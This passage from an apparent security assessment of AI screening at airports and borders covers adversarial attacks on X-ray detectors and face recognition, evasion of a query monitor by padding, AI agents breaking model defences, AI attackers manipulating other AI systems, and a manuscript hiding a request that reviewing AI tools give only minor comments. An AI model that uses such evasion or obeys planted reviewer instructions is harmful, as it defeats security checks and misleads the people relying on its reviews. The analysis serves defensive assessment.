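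The usual reply is that a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows everything about it. Experience supports this standard, since many defences that looked strong against ordinary attacks failed once researchers designed attacks specifically to beat them. Farrell's brief likewise warns that attackers can get round new defences very quickly. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a model secure on its own would be ideal, but they object that reviewers dismiss any protection that sits outside the model. For example, all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit either filter the inputs or change the model's training, and none monitors people for suspicious behaviour.

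The team attacked an image classifier 100 times with each of two methods and counted the queries to see how noticeable an attacker's preparation would be. A successful white-box attack took about 7 queries on average, and a successful black-box attack about 63. After the team trained the classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust, the averages rose to 21 and 72. Successive queries were very similar because each was a slight adjustment of the one before. When a monitor raised an alert on near-duplicates, white-box attacks on the more robust classifier succeeded in only 7 of 100 trials and black-box attacks in 13.

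The monitor had a limited memory, and attackers who padded their queries with enough harmless ones could get past it almost every time. This took many more queries, and the attackers had to guess how much padding was enough.

These query counts are, if anything, a bigger obstacle at a physical checkpoint, where each query would be a trip through security. With a 5% chance of getting caught on each trip, an attacker would complete 63 trips without being caught about 4% of the time. Developing the attack on a stand-in model avoids those trips, but the attack must then also work on the real system, and the attacker can find out whether it does only by trying it there.

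Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed four documented cases, and in each the attacker had either leaked information or unlimited attempts without penalty. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, left source code and security credentials on a badly configured server. Security researchers found them, and an attacker could have used them to download information about the model and practise on it. In China, two fraudsters animated photographs of faces and fed them into an identity-checking app on a modified phone, bypassing its camera. They could apparently retry without penalty, and used the fake identities to issue false tax invoices.

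Only the Chinese case involved actual criminals. Researchers carried out or discovered the other three, including the security company Kaspersky's test of its own malware detector. Four cases are too few to show how attackers usually behave, but they suggest checking, for each system on the inventory, whether anyone can query the model from outside and whether its code or parameters are stored somewhere exposed. For instance, agents query Mobile Fortify from their phones. An outsider should not be able to use it, but whether someone could do so with a stolen phone depends on log-in and monitoring rules, not on the face matching algorithm.

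### What AI agents change

RAND made its argument about cost in 2022, when designing an attack required a specialist. AI agents, which can write and run software with little supervision, now do part of that work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial examples. In the March 2025 version, coding agents designed for other tasks broke none. An agent built for the purpose broke 18 of 24 textbook-style defences but only 9 of 51 in real-world code. In a later version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the textbook-style defences and 37% of the real-world ones. Newer models had improved mostly on the real-world defences, of which Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models have advanced a long way since then, so 37% is best read as a lower bound on what agents can do in late 2026.

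Agents can also improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with full access to language models devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning known techniques.

Expertise and programming time are much weaker barriers than RAND assumed. Someone who could not have trained a stand-in model in 2022 can now have an agent write the code, run the experiments and fix the errors. An assessor should no longer rate an attack as unlikely just because it requires a doctorate in machine learning.

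AI has reduced the other requirements less. An agent cannot carry a suitcase through a checkpoint or stand in front of a camera. It can train a substitute model only on data that somebody has obtained, and it cannot find out how the deployed system responds unless somebody tests it. *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much seeing responses can help, using 21 scenarios in which AI attackers tried to manipulate other AI systems. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time with their first message, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they could read the replies and adapt over 15 rounds. They had the advantage that the defending systems did not remember earlier rounds, which an attacker would not have against an officer who remembers faces. The percentages don't carry over to scanners because the defending systems were language models, but an attacker who gets one attempt and no explanation is in roughly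 the same position as one limited to a first message.

RAND's conclusion still partly holds. Its case against the patches rested largely on the limits of what a distant camera can resolve, which better software does not change. But its claim that attacks are hard to design is much weaker now. Crude concealment may still take fewer resources, since it needs no model, but the difference has narrowed.

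Defenders also benefit from this fall in cost. An agency that has the real model, real scans and permission to make unlimited attempts can run AI agents under far better conditions than an outsider can. This makes it harder to justify buying a detector that nobody has tried to fool.

### Routes through suppliers

A supplier's staff may already have access that a passenger lacks, and an attacker could exploit it in four main ways. They could alter the training data so that the model learns to ignore something. They could tamper with a model update before it is sent to the machines, perhaps affecting every airport at once. They could misuse a technician's maintenance access to equipment that the public can't touch. Or they could steal images that the system has collected.

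An attacker who can read and copy files can steal images, but tampering with a screening model requires the ability to change files, and the change must survive any testing done before the new version goes into use. Public evidence from DHS shows that suppliers have copied images without permission, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone has tampered with one of its screening models.

The best documented case began in 2018 as a CBP pilot project at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas, to test whether cameras could photograph people in moving cars well enough for face matching. CBP hired Unisys, which hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to install the cameras. According to the DHS inspector general's *Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), Perceptics staff visited the site at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019 with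 approved work orders for maintenance. While there, they copied travellers' images onto an unencrypted USB drive and took it back to their office in Tennessee. Unisys found that they had wanted the images to improve their product's performance.

Sometime before 13 May 2019, a hacker broke into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company did not pay, and the hacker put more than 9,000 files on the dark web. The breach compromised about 184,000 face images, or roughly 100,000 without duplicates. CBP found 19 of them among the published files. Perceptics was also storing 105,000 licence plate images from earlier projects, which it had obtained with permission but kept beyond the one year allowed.

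CBP had taken many of the usual precautions. Perceptics' employees had completed security and privacy training, the contracts contained the required clauses, and CBP had produced 56 privacy documents during the wider program's development. But the computer at the crossing had an open USB port and stored its images unencrypted. The contract required the companies to report an incident within an hour, yet CBP found out from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys. CBP maintained that it had done what was required to protect the data. If so, the requirements were inadequate, and an assessor who had checked only the paperwork would have missed the open port and the unencrypted images.

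The harm to travellers may have been modest. The images were not linked to names or other personal details, and CBP's privacy office rated the risk to the people in them as low. The technical documents that the hacker also stole may have been more useful to a future attacker. They included system configurations and schematics from CBP's licence plate reader programs, which could save an attacker a good deal of reconnaissance. The face images might in principle help to train a stand-in model, since they came from the right kind of camera, but the small effect of blurring in the RAND experiment suggests that they would add little to the photographs already available. DHS OIG reported no sign that anyone had used the stolen files against a border system.

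CBP accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including routine checks of suppliers' equipment. In September 2026 the same office reported a similar weakness at TSA, where the identity-scanner vendor had unmonitored access to passport and licence images. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that is openly hostile to the program, reports that the access occurred during troubleshooting and software improvements, and that TSA had no policy to govern it, no log of what left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies. The post also notes that the scanners' routine deletion of passenger data passed the audit.

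Kimery writes that the vendor could copy images, while Bureaucracy Times reports the copying as fact and says that TSA never told the passengers concerned. Without a log, TSA may be unable to tell how many images left the system. Neither account reports that the images reached criminals or appeared online, as some did in 2019. Cope and Ladun see serious privacy implications for the millions of passengers who don't opt out of the face check. Their concern is justified even if nobody has misused an image, because a passport page, unlike the anonymous faces from Texas, links a face to a name, a date of birth and a document number.

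TSA agreed to all three recommendations about the vendor, but one was still unresolved when Bureaucracy Times wrote about the audit. The details of the audit's covert checkpoint tests remain classified.

Both cases involved unauthorised or unsupervised copying, and we can only infer whether the same access would have allowed tampering. A vendor that improves a scanner's software must be able to change it, so a dishonest employee, or a hacker with that employee's credentials, might be able to install something harmful. Someone with access to an open USB port could load files as well as copy them. But an attacker would still have to produce an altered model that worked normally for everyone else, get it through acceptance tests, and know which machine or traveller it would affect. Press accounts of the 2026 audit do not say whether the inspector general looked for changes to the matching software,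 so the lack of reported tampering is only weak evidence that none occurred.

An attacker could also get in through the agencies' own accounts. In an audit published at the end of September 2026, the inspector general found that TSA had not secured its privileged accounts, which carry extra powers over a system, and had not consistently closed the accounts of people who had left. *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the auditors attributed these failings to staff shortages, limited time and resources, and inadequate policies. TSA has since begun monthly reviews of access. The inspector general had reported similar failings at CBP a few weeks earlier.

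As Wilkinson describes it, the audit covers TSA's IT in general and does not establish whether any of these accounts could reach a bag detector or a face matcher. An assessor inside the agency can find out by listing everyone who can change each model, its training data or its updates, including suppliers' staff and people who have left, and checking whether a log would record their changes.

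## Assessing baggage screening

A smuggler without a supplier's help can influence a bag detector only through what goes into the bag. The scanner sends its image to both the detection software and an officer, so someone who fools the software prevents the alarm, but the item is still in the image and in the bag.

Airport checkpoints screen carry-on bags with either CT scanners or older X-ray units that make flat images. Checked bags go through separate equipment, because Congress required explosives screening for all of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the checkpoint CT scanners as similar to the machines that already screen checked bags.

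### What an X-ray image records

An X-ray machine measures how much of its beam gets through the bag. For a beam passing through a single uniform object, the attenuation law is

I = I0·exp(−μx)

Here I0 is the beam's intensity going in, I is its intensity coming out, and x is the thickness of the object. The attenuation coefficient μ describes how strongly the material weakens the beam per unit of length. It depends on the material's density, the atoms in it and the energy of the X-rays. The law holds because every thin slice of the material removes the same fraction of the beam that reaches it. If μ is 0.2 per centimetre and the object is 5 cm thick, the exponent is −1 and about 37% of the beam gets through.

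Visible colour does not appear in this formula. Software adds the colours on an officer's screen to indicate the type of material, typically orange for organic substances and blue for metals. A printed pattern can fool an ordinary camera because inks reflect light differently, but a layer of ink is far too thin to affect X-rays noticeably. Even if the ink's μ were as high as 1 per centimetre, a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick would stop only 0.1% of the beam, and a red ink would stop about as much as a green one of similar composition. The stickers and patches in much of the research on evasion would therefore be practically invisible in a scan. An attacker has to put a more substantial object into the bag, and an officer can also see that object and pick it up.

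When several objects lie in the beam's path, their contributions add up, and the exponent becomes −(μ1x1 + μ2x2 + …). A single reading gives only the total, so five centimetres of a material with a μ of 0.2 lets through the same 37% as one centimetre of a material with a μ of 1. Overlapping objects are therefore hard for both people and software to tell apart in a flat image.

### The X-Adv study

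In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed to be the first study of physical attacks on the detection of prohibited items in X-ray images. The attacker can add objects to a bag but cannot touch the scanner or its software, and does not simply cover up the prohibited item. The study covers white-box and black-box attacks. In the black-box attack, the attacker develops the objects using a different detection model and relies on them also working against the target model.

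The team attacked four detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose models that detect objects in pictures, while DOAM and LIM are specialised for X-ray images. The tests used two public datasets. OPIXray contains 8,885 synthetic images of knives, scissors and other cutting tools. HiXray contains 45,364 images from airport scanners of items such as laptops, phones, portable chargers and water.

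The results are given in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct, averaged over different thresholds and types of item. It is not the share of items found, so a score of 23 does not mean that the detector missed 77% of the knives. The scores on OPIXray were:

| Detector | Ordinary images | With added objects not designed to fool it | White-box attack | Attacks transferred from the other three models |
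|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72 | 61 | 19 | 27–46 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 53 | 23 | 28–30 |
| DOAM | 74 | 68 | 23 | 39–55 |
| LIM | 73 | 66 | 22 | 39–54 |

Objects not designed to mislead the software lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, roughly the effect of a little extra clutter. The white-box attack lowered them by 42 to 53 points. On average, the score fell from 71 to 22 when the attacker had the model and to 39 when the attacker had only a different one, so the attack kept about two-thirds of its effect without access to the model. The same was true on HiXray, where the average fell from 65 to 36 with the model and to 45 without it. The attack barely affected the detection of laptops, perhaps because they take up so much of the image. All four detectors scored practically zero on non-metallic lighters before any attack.

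A real attack would probably transfer less well. The four models contained the same type of image-processing network and started from the same pre-trained weights, and the stand-in and the target learned from the same dataset. A manufacturer's detector is likely to have less in common with an outsider's copy. However, the attacker's data does not have to match the item exactly. Objects developed on HiXray's categories still reduced DOAM's score on cutting tools to 29.

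The scores also exaggerate the danger in one respect. The main attack counts as a success if the detector gives an item the wrong label, such as calling a straight knife a folding knife, but an officer would still get an alarm. In a second experiment, the team tried to make the detector classify everything as background. The score fell less, to 39 instead of 23, but the detector missed more items, 1,632 instead of 1,274. The second attack would therefore be more useful to a smuggler, even though it looks weaker by the usual measure. Both counts assume that the detector reports an item only when its confidence is at least 0.8, and an agency could choose a lower threshold if it accepted more false alarms.

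### The test on a commercial scanner

Liu and colleagues then put real objects through a type of commercial scanner common at railway stations and airports, and collected 80 images of bags containing the attack objects. They ran the images through their own versions of DOAM, LIM and Faster R-CNN, which they had trained on other scans from the same type of machine. They could not use the manufacturer's detection software because it is a trade secret.

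On ordinary bags, these detectors scored 91 to 96. They scored 25 to 33 when the attack objects were arranged as the method required, 51 to 57 when the arrangement changed slightly, and 76 or 77 when it was random. This is a serious limitation for an attacker, since the contents of a bag shift on the way to the scanner. The physical test did not include a comparison with objects that weren't designed to fool the software, so clutter may explain part of the remaining loss.

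The paper says that the team successfully attacked a commercial inspection system. The scanner was commercial, but the detection software, which this kind of attack has to fool, was not. The test showed that the effect survives real X-ray imaging, but not whether the attack would work against any product that an airport uses.

### Countermeasures

The simplest defence that Liu and colleagues tried was to add patches resembling attack objects to some of the training images. This raised DOAM's score under attack from 23 to 47 and left its score on ordinary images at 74. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from correctly labelled examples of the attack, worked better. An SSD detector trained this way scored 53 under attack, compared with 19 without the training, and scored no lower on ordinary images. Training against a generic digital attack gave little protection. With real scans,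 the scores under attack were 33 with no defence, 51 with the added patches and 59 with adversarial training.

They also trained a separate classifier to recognise images that contained attack objects. It was right only 57% to 77% of the time, and they concluded that it failed to generalise to a new attack. But when given one attacked image and one clean image, it scored the attacked image higher about 97% to 99% of the time. The classifier could evidently distinguish the two, so its low accuracy was probably due to a badly placed threshold. An agency with a few examples of the new attack might be able to correct the threshold easily.

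Unlike the defences in RAND's experiment, these reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly, so there seems to be little reason not to use them. However, the test objects were made with the same method as those used to train the most successful defence, and the attacker did not adapt to any of the defences. Even with the best defence, the detector scored 20 points lower on these objects than it ordinarily does.

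Liu and colleagues add that a real attacker would still struggle to carry a prohibited item through, because human inspectors help check the luggage. The team reported the results to two providers of X-ray inspection services and an airport checkpoint, and advised the checkpoint to pay attention to its use of inspectors.

### Clutter, concealment and deliberate attack

Research since then has concentrated on two other problems: crowded bags and differences between scanners. *XSeg* (2026) describes how overlapping materials distort the colours in an image, and how a model trained on one machine may need expensive retraining before it works on another. It also notes that existing datasets cover fewer than 21 types of threat. *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (2025) uses 14,219 images from three machines to test how detectors trained on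 images from one machine perform on images from another.

*CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to perform consistently across five groups of images with different backgrounds, so that it would rely less on whatever surrounded an item. When it only had to decide whether something was a threat, it found 1,697 of 1,807 prohibited items, a miss rate of about 6%. The paper reports that it found 84% and 80% of the items in two datasets it had not trained on, so its miss rate rose to 16–20% even though nobody was trying to fool it.

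These figures deserve some caution. One of the unfamiliar datasets, HiXray, consists largely of everyday items like laptops and water, while the training categories that the paper discusses are mostly weapons and tools. It is unclear how a detector could score so well on categories it had never learned. Another reason for caution is that the manuscript contains a request that any reviewer who uploads it to ChatGPT give only minor comments.

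Hossain and colleagues cite X-Adv as evidence that detectors are vulnerable, but do not report testing their own detector against an attacker. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compares ten detection methods on six public datasets, none of which is X-Adv's set of attacked images. Detectors have clearly improved since 2023, but there is little public evidence that they have become harder to attack.

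Results on clutter can't fill this gap, because they measure a detector's average performance rather than its worst case. Let *m*(*b*) be the chance that a detector misses a prohibited item in bag *b*. A test on crowded bags estimates the average of *m*(*b*) over the kinds of bags in the test. An attacker looks for a bag in which *m*(*b*) is high, so the relevant number is closer to the maximum over all the bags that the attacker could pack. Training on more varied bags may also reduce that maximum, but only a test that searches for bags in which *m*(*b*) is high can show whether it has.

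Ordinary concealment lies between the two. The 2025 study of hybrid architectures uses a test set with 5,055 images of deliberately hidden objects. Someone packed those items to be hard to see, but did not work out which arrangement would mislead a particular model. An assessor should ask for results on such images too, since RAND found that simple methods can do as much damage as sophisticated ones. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that crude shielding can make an item disappear from the detector's results, but that people at the checkpoint would easily notice the shielding.

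### Extra energies, extra views and CT

Dual-energy scanners measure how much of the beam gets through at a lower and a higher X-ray energy. At low energies, μ rises steeply with atomic number, while at high energies it depends mainly on density, so two objects that look the same at one energy usually differ at the other. In the earlier example, 5 cm of one material and 1 cm of another both let 37% of the beam through. If their coefficients at the higher energy were 0.15 and 0.5, they would let through 47% and 61%, and software could tell them apart.

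This helps with clutter, but it may not stop an attacker. Commercial dual-energy scanners use the two measurements to choose the colours in the image, and X-Adv's physical attack worked on such images, so the attacked detectors already had at least some information about materials. Hossain and colleagues did not have the original measurements either, and approximated them from the colours in published images. A detector that used the raw data from both energies might be more resistant, but their results do not establish this.

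A second viewing angle is another way to separate overlapping objects. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2025) reports improvements of up to 24.7% for umbrellas, one of the hardest categories in its data. *Delving into End-to-End Dual-View Prohibited Item Detection for Security Inspection System* (Jia, Ma and Chen, 2025) says that dual-view machines now outnumber single-view ones. The X-Adv results are for single images. Attacking a dual-view machine should be harder because the attack would have to work from both angles at once, but how much harder is an open question.

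CT goes further by measuring the beam from many directions and calculating μ at each point inside the bag, whereas a flat image records only the total along each line. Objects that overlap from one angle appear in different places in the three-dimensional image. An added object is therefore much less likely to blend with the prohibited item, and the bag's orientation matters less.

A CT detector could still be vulnerable, because a neural network that searches a three-dimensional scan also takes an item's surroundings into account, which an attacker could in principle exploit. There is no obvious way to convert X-Adv's scores into an estimate for CT, since the image, the software and often the target differ. X-Adv's physical test involved knives and scissors, while TSA describes its checkpoint algorithms mainly as a way to detect explosives. Detecting an explosive may depend more on material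 properties than on shape.

Research on CT detection also started later. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (2020) was, as far as its authors knew, the first attempt to use deep neural networks to find prohibited items in CT scans of baggage. A follow-up, *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020), extended the work to several types of item in a single system. Both used real scans, but neither studied deliberate attacks. There appears to be no published physical attack on a CT baggage detector, successful or otherwise, though manufacturers and government laboratories may have tested such attacks in secret. An outside assessor can say only that CT removes some of the conditions that helped X-Adv and that the remaining risk is unknown.

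### What officers add

An officer looking at the scan provides a different kind of check from a second algorithm. There is no particular reason to expect attack objects that exploit how a neural network processes an image to mislead a person as well. In X-Adv the prohibited item stayed uncovered, so an attentive inspector might well have recognised it or wondered what the other objects were. Liu and colleagues' reassurance about human checks is therefore a reasonable expectation, but they report no trial with inspectors to support it.

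The value of this check depends on how often officers catch threats in bags the software has passed. Their performance across all bags could be misleading, because an officer may do very well when a box on the screen marks the suspicious area and much worse without one. An agency that measures only the combined performance of officers and software on ordinary test bags will not notice this difference, because the software catches most of the threats and the officers rarely have to find one unaided.

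*AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for airports, calls this problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Its examples are Tesla drivers who failed to intervene despite clear warning signs and airline crews who did not fully understand the automation on Boeing aircraft. The guidebook concludes that even trained professionals are susceptible, and that the person in charge may end up responsible in theory but disengaged in practice. These cases come from other industries, and the guidebook gives no measurements from baggage checkpoints.

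At a checkpoint, the bias would do the most harm when officers treat the absence of an alarm as clearance. This is more likely if the software is usually right, threats are rare and the queue is long. An agency would make this official policy if it showed officers only the images the software had flagged. That would save much work, but, as with CBP's surveillance towers, nobody would look for threats the software had missed.

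Agencies can partly protect the officer's independence. They could have officers judge some images before the software's marks appear, or insert images of threats the software is known to miss and record how many the officers find. Both would take time, and the first would slow the line. The results would give an assessor a number for comparing missions, instead of a general assurance that a human is involved.

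### When there are too many alarms

False alarms can also weaken the human check. Holden and colleagues describe security cameras that mistake squirrels and birds for intruders, and warn that such alarms can overwhelm staff and make them less alert to real threats. Baggage alarms could have a similar effect, because an officer who has opened hundreds of bags without finding anything dangerous has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

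TSA screens so many bags that even a small increase in the false alarm rate adds a lot of work for officers. It screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to *TSA Modernization* (Sununu, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the main US airlines. That is about 5.75 million a day, so an increase of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would mean about 57,500 more searches every day. If each took three minutes, officers would spend almost 2,900 more hours a day on searches.

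Published research often makes false alarms look like a smaller problem than they are. About a quarter of the alarms from Hossain and colleagues' detector were false, but their test included 1,807 prohibited items. Almost every bag at a checkpoint is harmless, so nearly all the alarms there would be false even if the software worked just as well.

An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose, to occupy the officers or persuade a supervisor to make the detector less sensitive. The tactic has drawbacks for the attacker, because it draws attention to the people carrying the bags and those bags get a closer look. The greater danger is probably that officers at a busy checkpoint will shorten their searches, or managers will raise the alarm threshold to get the queue moving, so that every other bag gets less scrutiny. A checkpoint should have a rule for slowing the line or bringing in more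 staff when alarms build up, and should require somebody outside the checkpoint to approve any change to the threshold.

More staff may be hard to find. Sununu said TSA lost more than 1,100 officers during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, and an estimated 1,500 more afterward. During the 2026 shutdown, passengers at some airports queued for over three or four hours. An assessment based on a fully staffed checkpoint would overstate how many alarms officers can investigate properly.

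### CT at US checkpoints

TSA has been installing CT scanners for carry-on bags since 2020, but most of the planned machines are not yet in place. David Pekoske, then the agency's head, told Congress during the 2025 budget discussions that TSA needed 2,263 scanners and had bought about 40% of them, Passenger Terminal Today reported. That would be about 905, consistent with the Congressional Research Service's figure of almost 900 in May 2025, when the agency planned to bring the total to just over 1,000. These figures are for purchases, so fewer scanners may be in use.

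According to Sununu, TSA does not expect to have CT throughout the system until fiscal year 2049 at current funding levels, but could finish by 2029 with enough money. If about 1,360 machines remained to be bought in 2026, the slower schedule would mean buying roughly 60 a year. The airlines have an interest in faster deployment, but Sununu attributes the dates to TSA. Some airports are paying for their own equipment. Chris McLaughlin, who runs Dallas Fort Worth International Airport, testified alongside Sununu that the airport was funding its own security improvements and expected 47 of its more than 80 lanes to have advanced screening technology.

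For years, some bags will go through CT scanners and others through older X-ray machines. An assessor should keep a separate record for each type of machine instead of using a national average. A prohibited item that gets past the weakest checkpoint can reach other airports inside the secure area, so installing better scanners in some places reduces the risk by less than the share of bags they screen.

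DHS's inspector general found that 300 of TSA's new CT scanners processed bags more slowly than required, according to HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA’s Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*. The scanners improved detection but needed an upgrade almost immediately after purchase, and DHS did not assess the upgrade before TSA installed it. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the upgrade, but a new version of the detection software can change what a scanner misses, and an independent test before installation is one of the few opportunities to find out. DHS accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations for better oversight.

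TSA requested $390 million for checkpoint technology in its 2027 budget, including CT, identity checks and body scanners. HSToday's *TSA Warns Shutdown Has Pushed Agency to “Damage Control Mode”* (2026) reports that Ha Nguyen McNeill, the agency's acting head, told Congress in April that the shutdown had already hampered buying and installing the equipment. A House bill would provide about $226 million for checkpoint CT, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' bulletin *Airport Alert*.

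HigherGov's *Checkpoint Property Screening System (CPSS) Competitive Award* lists a government forecast for a further CT purchase worth more than $100 million, with an estimated award date of 30 September 2026. The contract would cover three sizes of scanner, plus installation and maintenance. A contract like this is the easiest place to require the tests that the public literature lacks. TSA could ask each bidder to let an independent team try to fool the detector on the actual scanner, with the methods kept secret and the test repeated whenever the software changes. It could also publish whether a product had passed without revealing the attack methods.

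## Assessing identity checks at airports and borders

Baggage screening won't catch someone on a watchlist who travels with a harmless suitcase and another person's document. Only the identity check can show that the traveller is not the person named on it. An automated border gate makes the same comparison as a TSA podium, but without an officer at the desk. The traveller puts a passport on a reader, and the gate compares the photograph stored on the passport's chip with a live one from its camera. If the two match and the gate finds no other problem, it opens. Otherwise an officer takes over. The issuing country digitally signs the data on the chip, so a gate that checks the signature will detect a photograph that a forger has replaced.

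Some border systems compare a traveler's face with photographs the government already holds instead of the picture on the document. Before a flight leaves, CBP's Traveler Verification Service uses the passenger list to assemble a small gallery of these photographs, from sources such as passports, visas and earlier border crossings. A camera at the boarding gate photographs each passenger, and the software searches the gallery for that face. This is identification, but on a far smaller scale than a police search. If the false match rate for a single comparison is 1 in 100,000 and the gallery holds 300 people, someone who is not in the gallery has about a 0.3% chance of matching at least one of them. That is about 300 times the chance against a single passport photograph, but far below the 63% for a gallery of 100,000.

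An impostor's options also differ between the two designs. In a one-to-one check, the impostor supplies the photograph, so they can look for a stolen or borrowed passport whose owner resembles them. In a gallery search, the agency supplies the photographs, so forging one doesn't help, and the impostor has to resemble someone expected on that flight. A morphed photograph in a genuine passport may defeat both designs, because the government's copy is the same morph.

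### Accuracy for honest travellers

In January 2025 DHS published test results for eight of its uses of face recognition and face capture. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* reports that the department tested the podium scanners in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Taking a usable picture and matching it each worked more than 99% of the time, and the check took 23 seconds on average. The matching rate was lowest, at 98%, for volunteers who identified as Black or African American.

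Matching failed for 2% of Black volunteers and for less than 1% of volunteers overall. At that rate, about 2,000 out of 100,000 Black travellers would have to go through the manual check.

The border systems had similar results. Matching rates varied by up to 2 or 3 percentage points with skin tone, race and age, and the lowest rate for any group was 97%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. DHS had designed this round of tests to detect only differences of 5 points or more, so it could not tell whether these smaller differences were real. The results are therefore also weak evidence that the systems work equally well for all groups.

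In TSA's trial of a system for PreCheck members, who get expedited screening, the largest problem arose before matching, when the software checked that the photograph contained a face. This step worked 93% of the time overall and between 88% and 97% of the time across different groups. TSA introduced a manual way to take the photograph, which adds two or three seconds. The matching itself was more than 99% accurate, so looking only at that figure would have missed the step that failed most often.

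All these percentages are success rates for travellers who presented their own documents, or one minus the false non-match rate, so a camera that accepted every face would score 100%. An assessor needs the false match rate at the threshold in use to judge how often the system would accept impostors, but neither news account of the DHS report gives it.

Testers usually calculate false match rates from pairs of unrelated people, so even a very low rate would mostly measure accidental resemblance. An attacker, however, can choose whom to resemble. Slides from NIST show two commercial algorithms wrongly matching a pair of twins, and a NIST researcher with her sister, at scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million ordinary pairs would reach. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3% of US births in 2022.

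Morphs provide the best evidence that accuracy and resistance to attack are separate. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that in May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST showed results for algorithms from five leading developers. Over seven years, the algorithms had become much better at recognising the same person in two photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

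### Attacks at the camera

People often use "deepfake" for several attacks that enter at different points and call for different safeguards:

| Attack | Where it enters | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack, such as a mask or photograph | In front of the camera, during the check | Liveness detection; an officer who is watching |
| AI-generated face or document in a remote application | On the applicant's own phone or computer | Secure capture; checking the document with its issuer; an appointment in person |
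| Morph in a genuine passport | In the passport application, perhaps years before the journey | Live photograph at enrolment; morph detection |

Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, divides a face check into two parts. Matching software checks whether the face resembles the stored picture, and liveness detection checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Most people's faces are easy to find online, but a stolen photograph is of little use to an impostor if liveness detection works.

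The international standard for testing liveness detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine travellers that it rejects as attacks. Testers should report the attack error rate separately for each type of attack. A detector that stops every printed photograph but misses half of all masks has an average miss rate of 25% in a test with equal numbers of each, yet an attacker who knows about the weakness can use a mask and get past the detector half the time.

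Neither rate shows how often an impostor gets through, because the fake must also match the person it imitates. Suppose a liveness detector misses 5% of masks and the matching software accepts 40% of them as the person they imitate. If the two results were independent, 2% of attempts would succeed. They probably aren't, since a carefully made mask is likely to do better against both the detector and the matching software, so an agency should test the complete system as well as its parts.

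Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports that when NIST combined the results of four of the best algorithms in its impersonation test, the combination did better than any single one. At a podium, the officer is a further safeguard. Automated gates depend much more on the software, because nobody stands beside them and one officer may be watching several at once.

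### Remote applications and generated documents

When people apply for a visa or travel permit on their own phones, the agency controls neither the camera nor the room. An applicant can hold a picture up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feed an image straight into the software (an injection attack), as the two Chinese fraudsters did with their modified phone. Idiap (2026), a Swiss research institute, lists the two separately. A detector that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss an injected video, so the app also needs to confirm that the picture came from the phone's own camera.

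AI can also generate images of identity documents, and Idiap's examples include some in which both the face and the text are synthetic. Because these documents exist only as pictures, they would be useless at a border gate that checks for a chip with a valid signature, but they might work for an online form that requires a photograph of the passport.

Face matching, however accurate, gives no protection here, because an attacker who invents both the portrait on the document and the "live" face can make them match. The agency has to check the document itself, for example by having the app read the passport's chip or by comparing the details with the issuing authority's records. In their guidance for agencies in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) point out that a fake document can also carry a morph.

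Australia's app for applying remotely for electronic travel permits includes liveness detection, and staff review the riskier applicants, according to a presentation by the Department of Home Affairs (Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*). Staff also check a sample of cases, on both sides of the threshold, that would not ordinarily be reviewed. This can reveal attacks that reviewing alerts alone would miss.

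In most breaches of the rule requiring a live photograph, the department suspected travel or immigration agents who arranged visas for money. Such an agent may only want to avoid calling a client back for another picture, so a failed liveness check does not prove that the applicant is an impostor. But the agent could also submit a stored photograph for a dishonest client.

Ngan and Grother suggest sending suspicious remote applicants to an office where staff can take the photograph. This works well if an office is nearby. But if a visa applicant's nearest consulate is in another country, a false alarm could force them to make a trip that costs more than the visa.

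### How a morph matches two people

In a morphing attack, someone applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their own face with another person's. If the issuing office accepts the photograph, the passport is genuine, with a working chip and a valid signature, and both people may be able to travel on it. The usual worry is that an accomplice with a clean record will apply for the passport, and someone border authorities are looking for will then use it.

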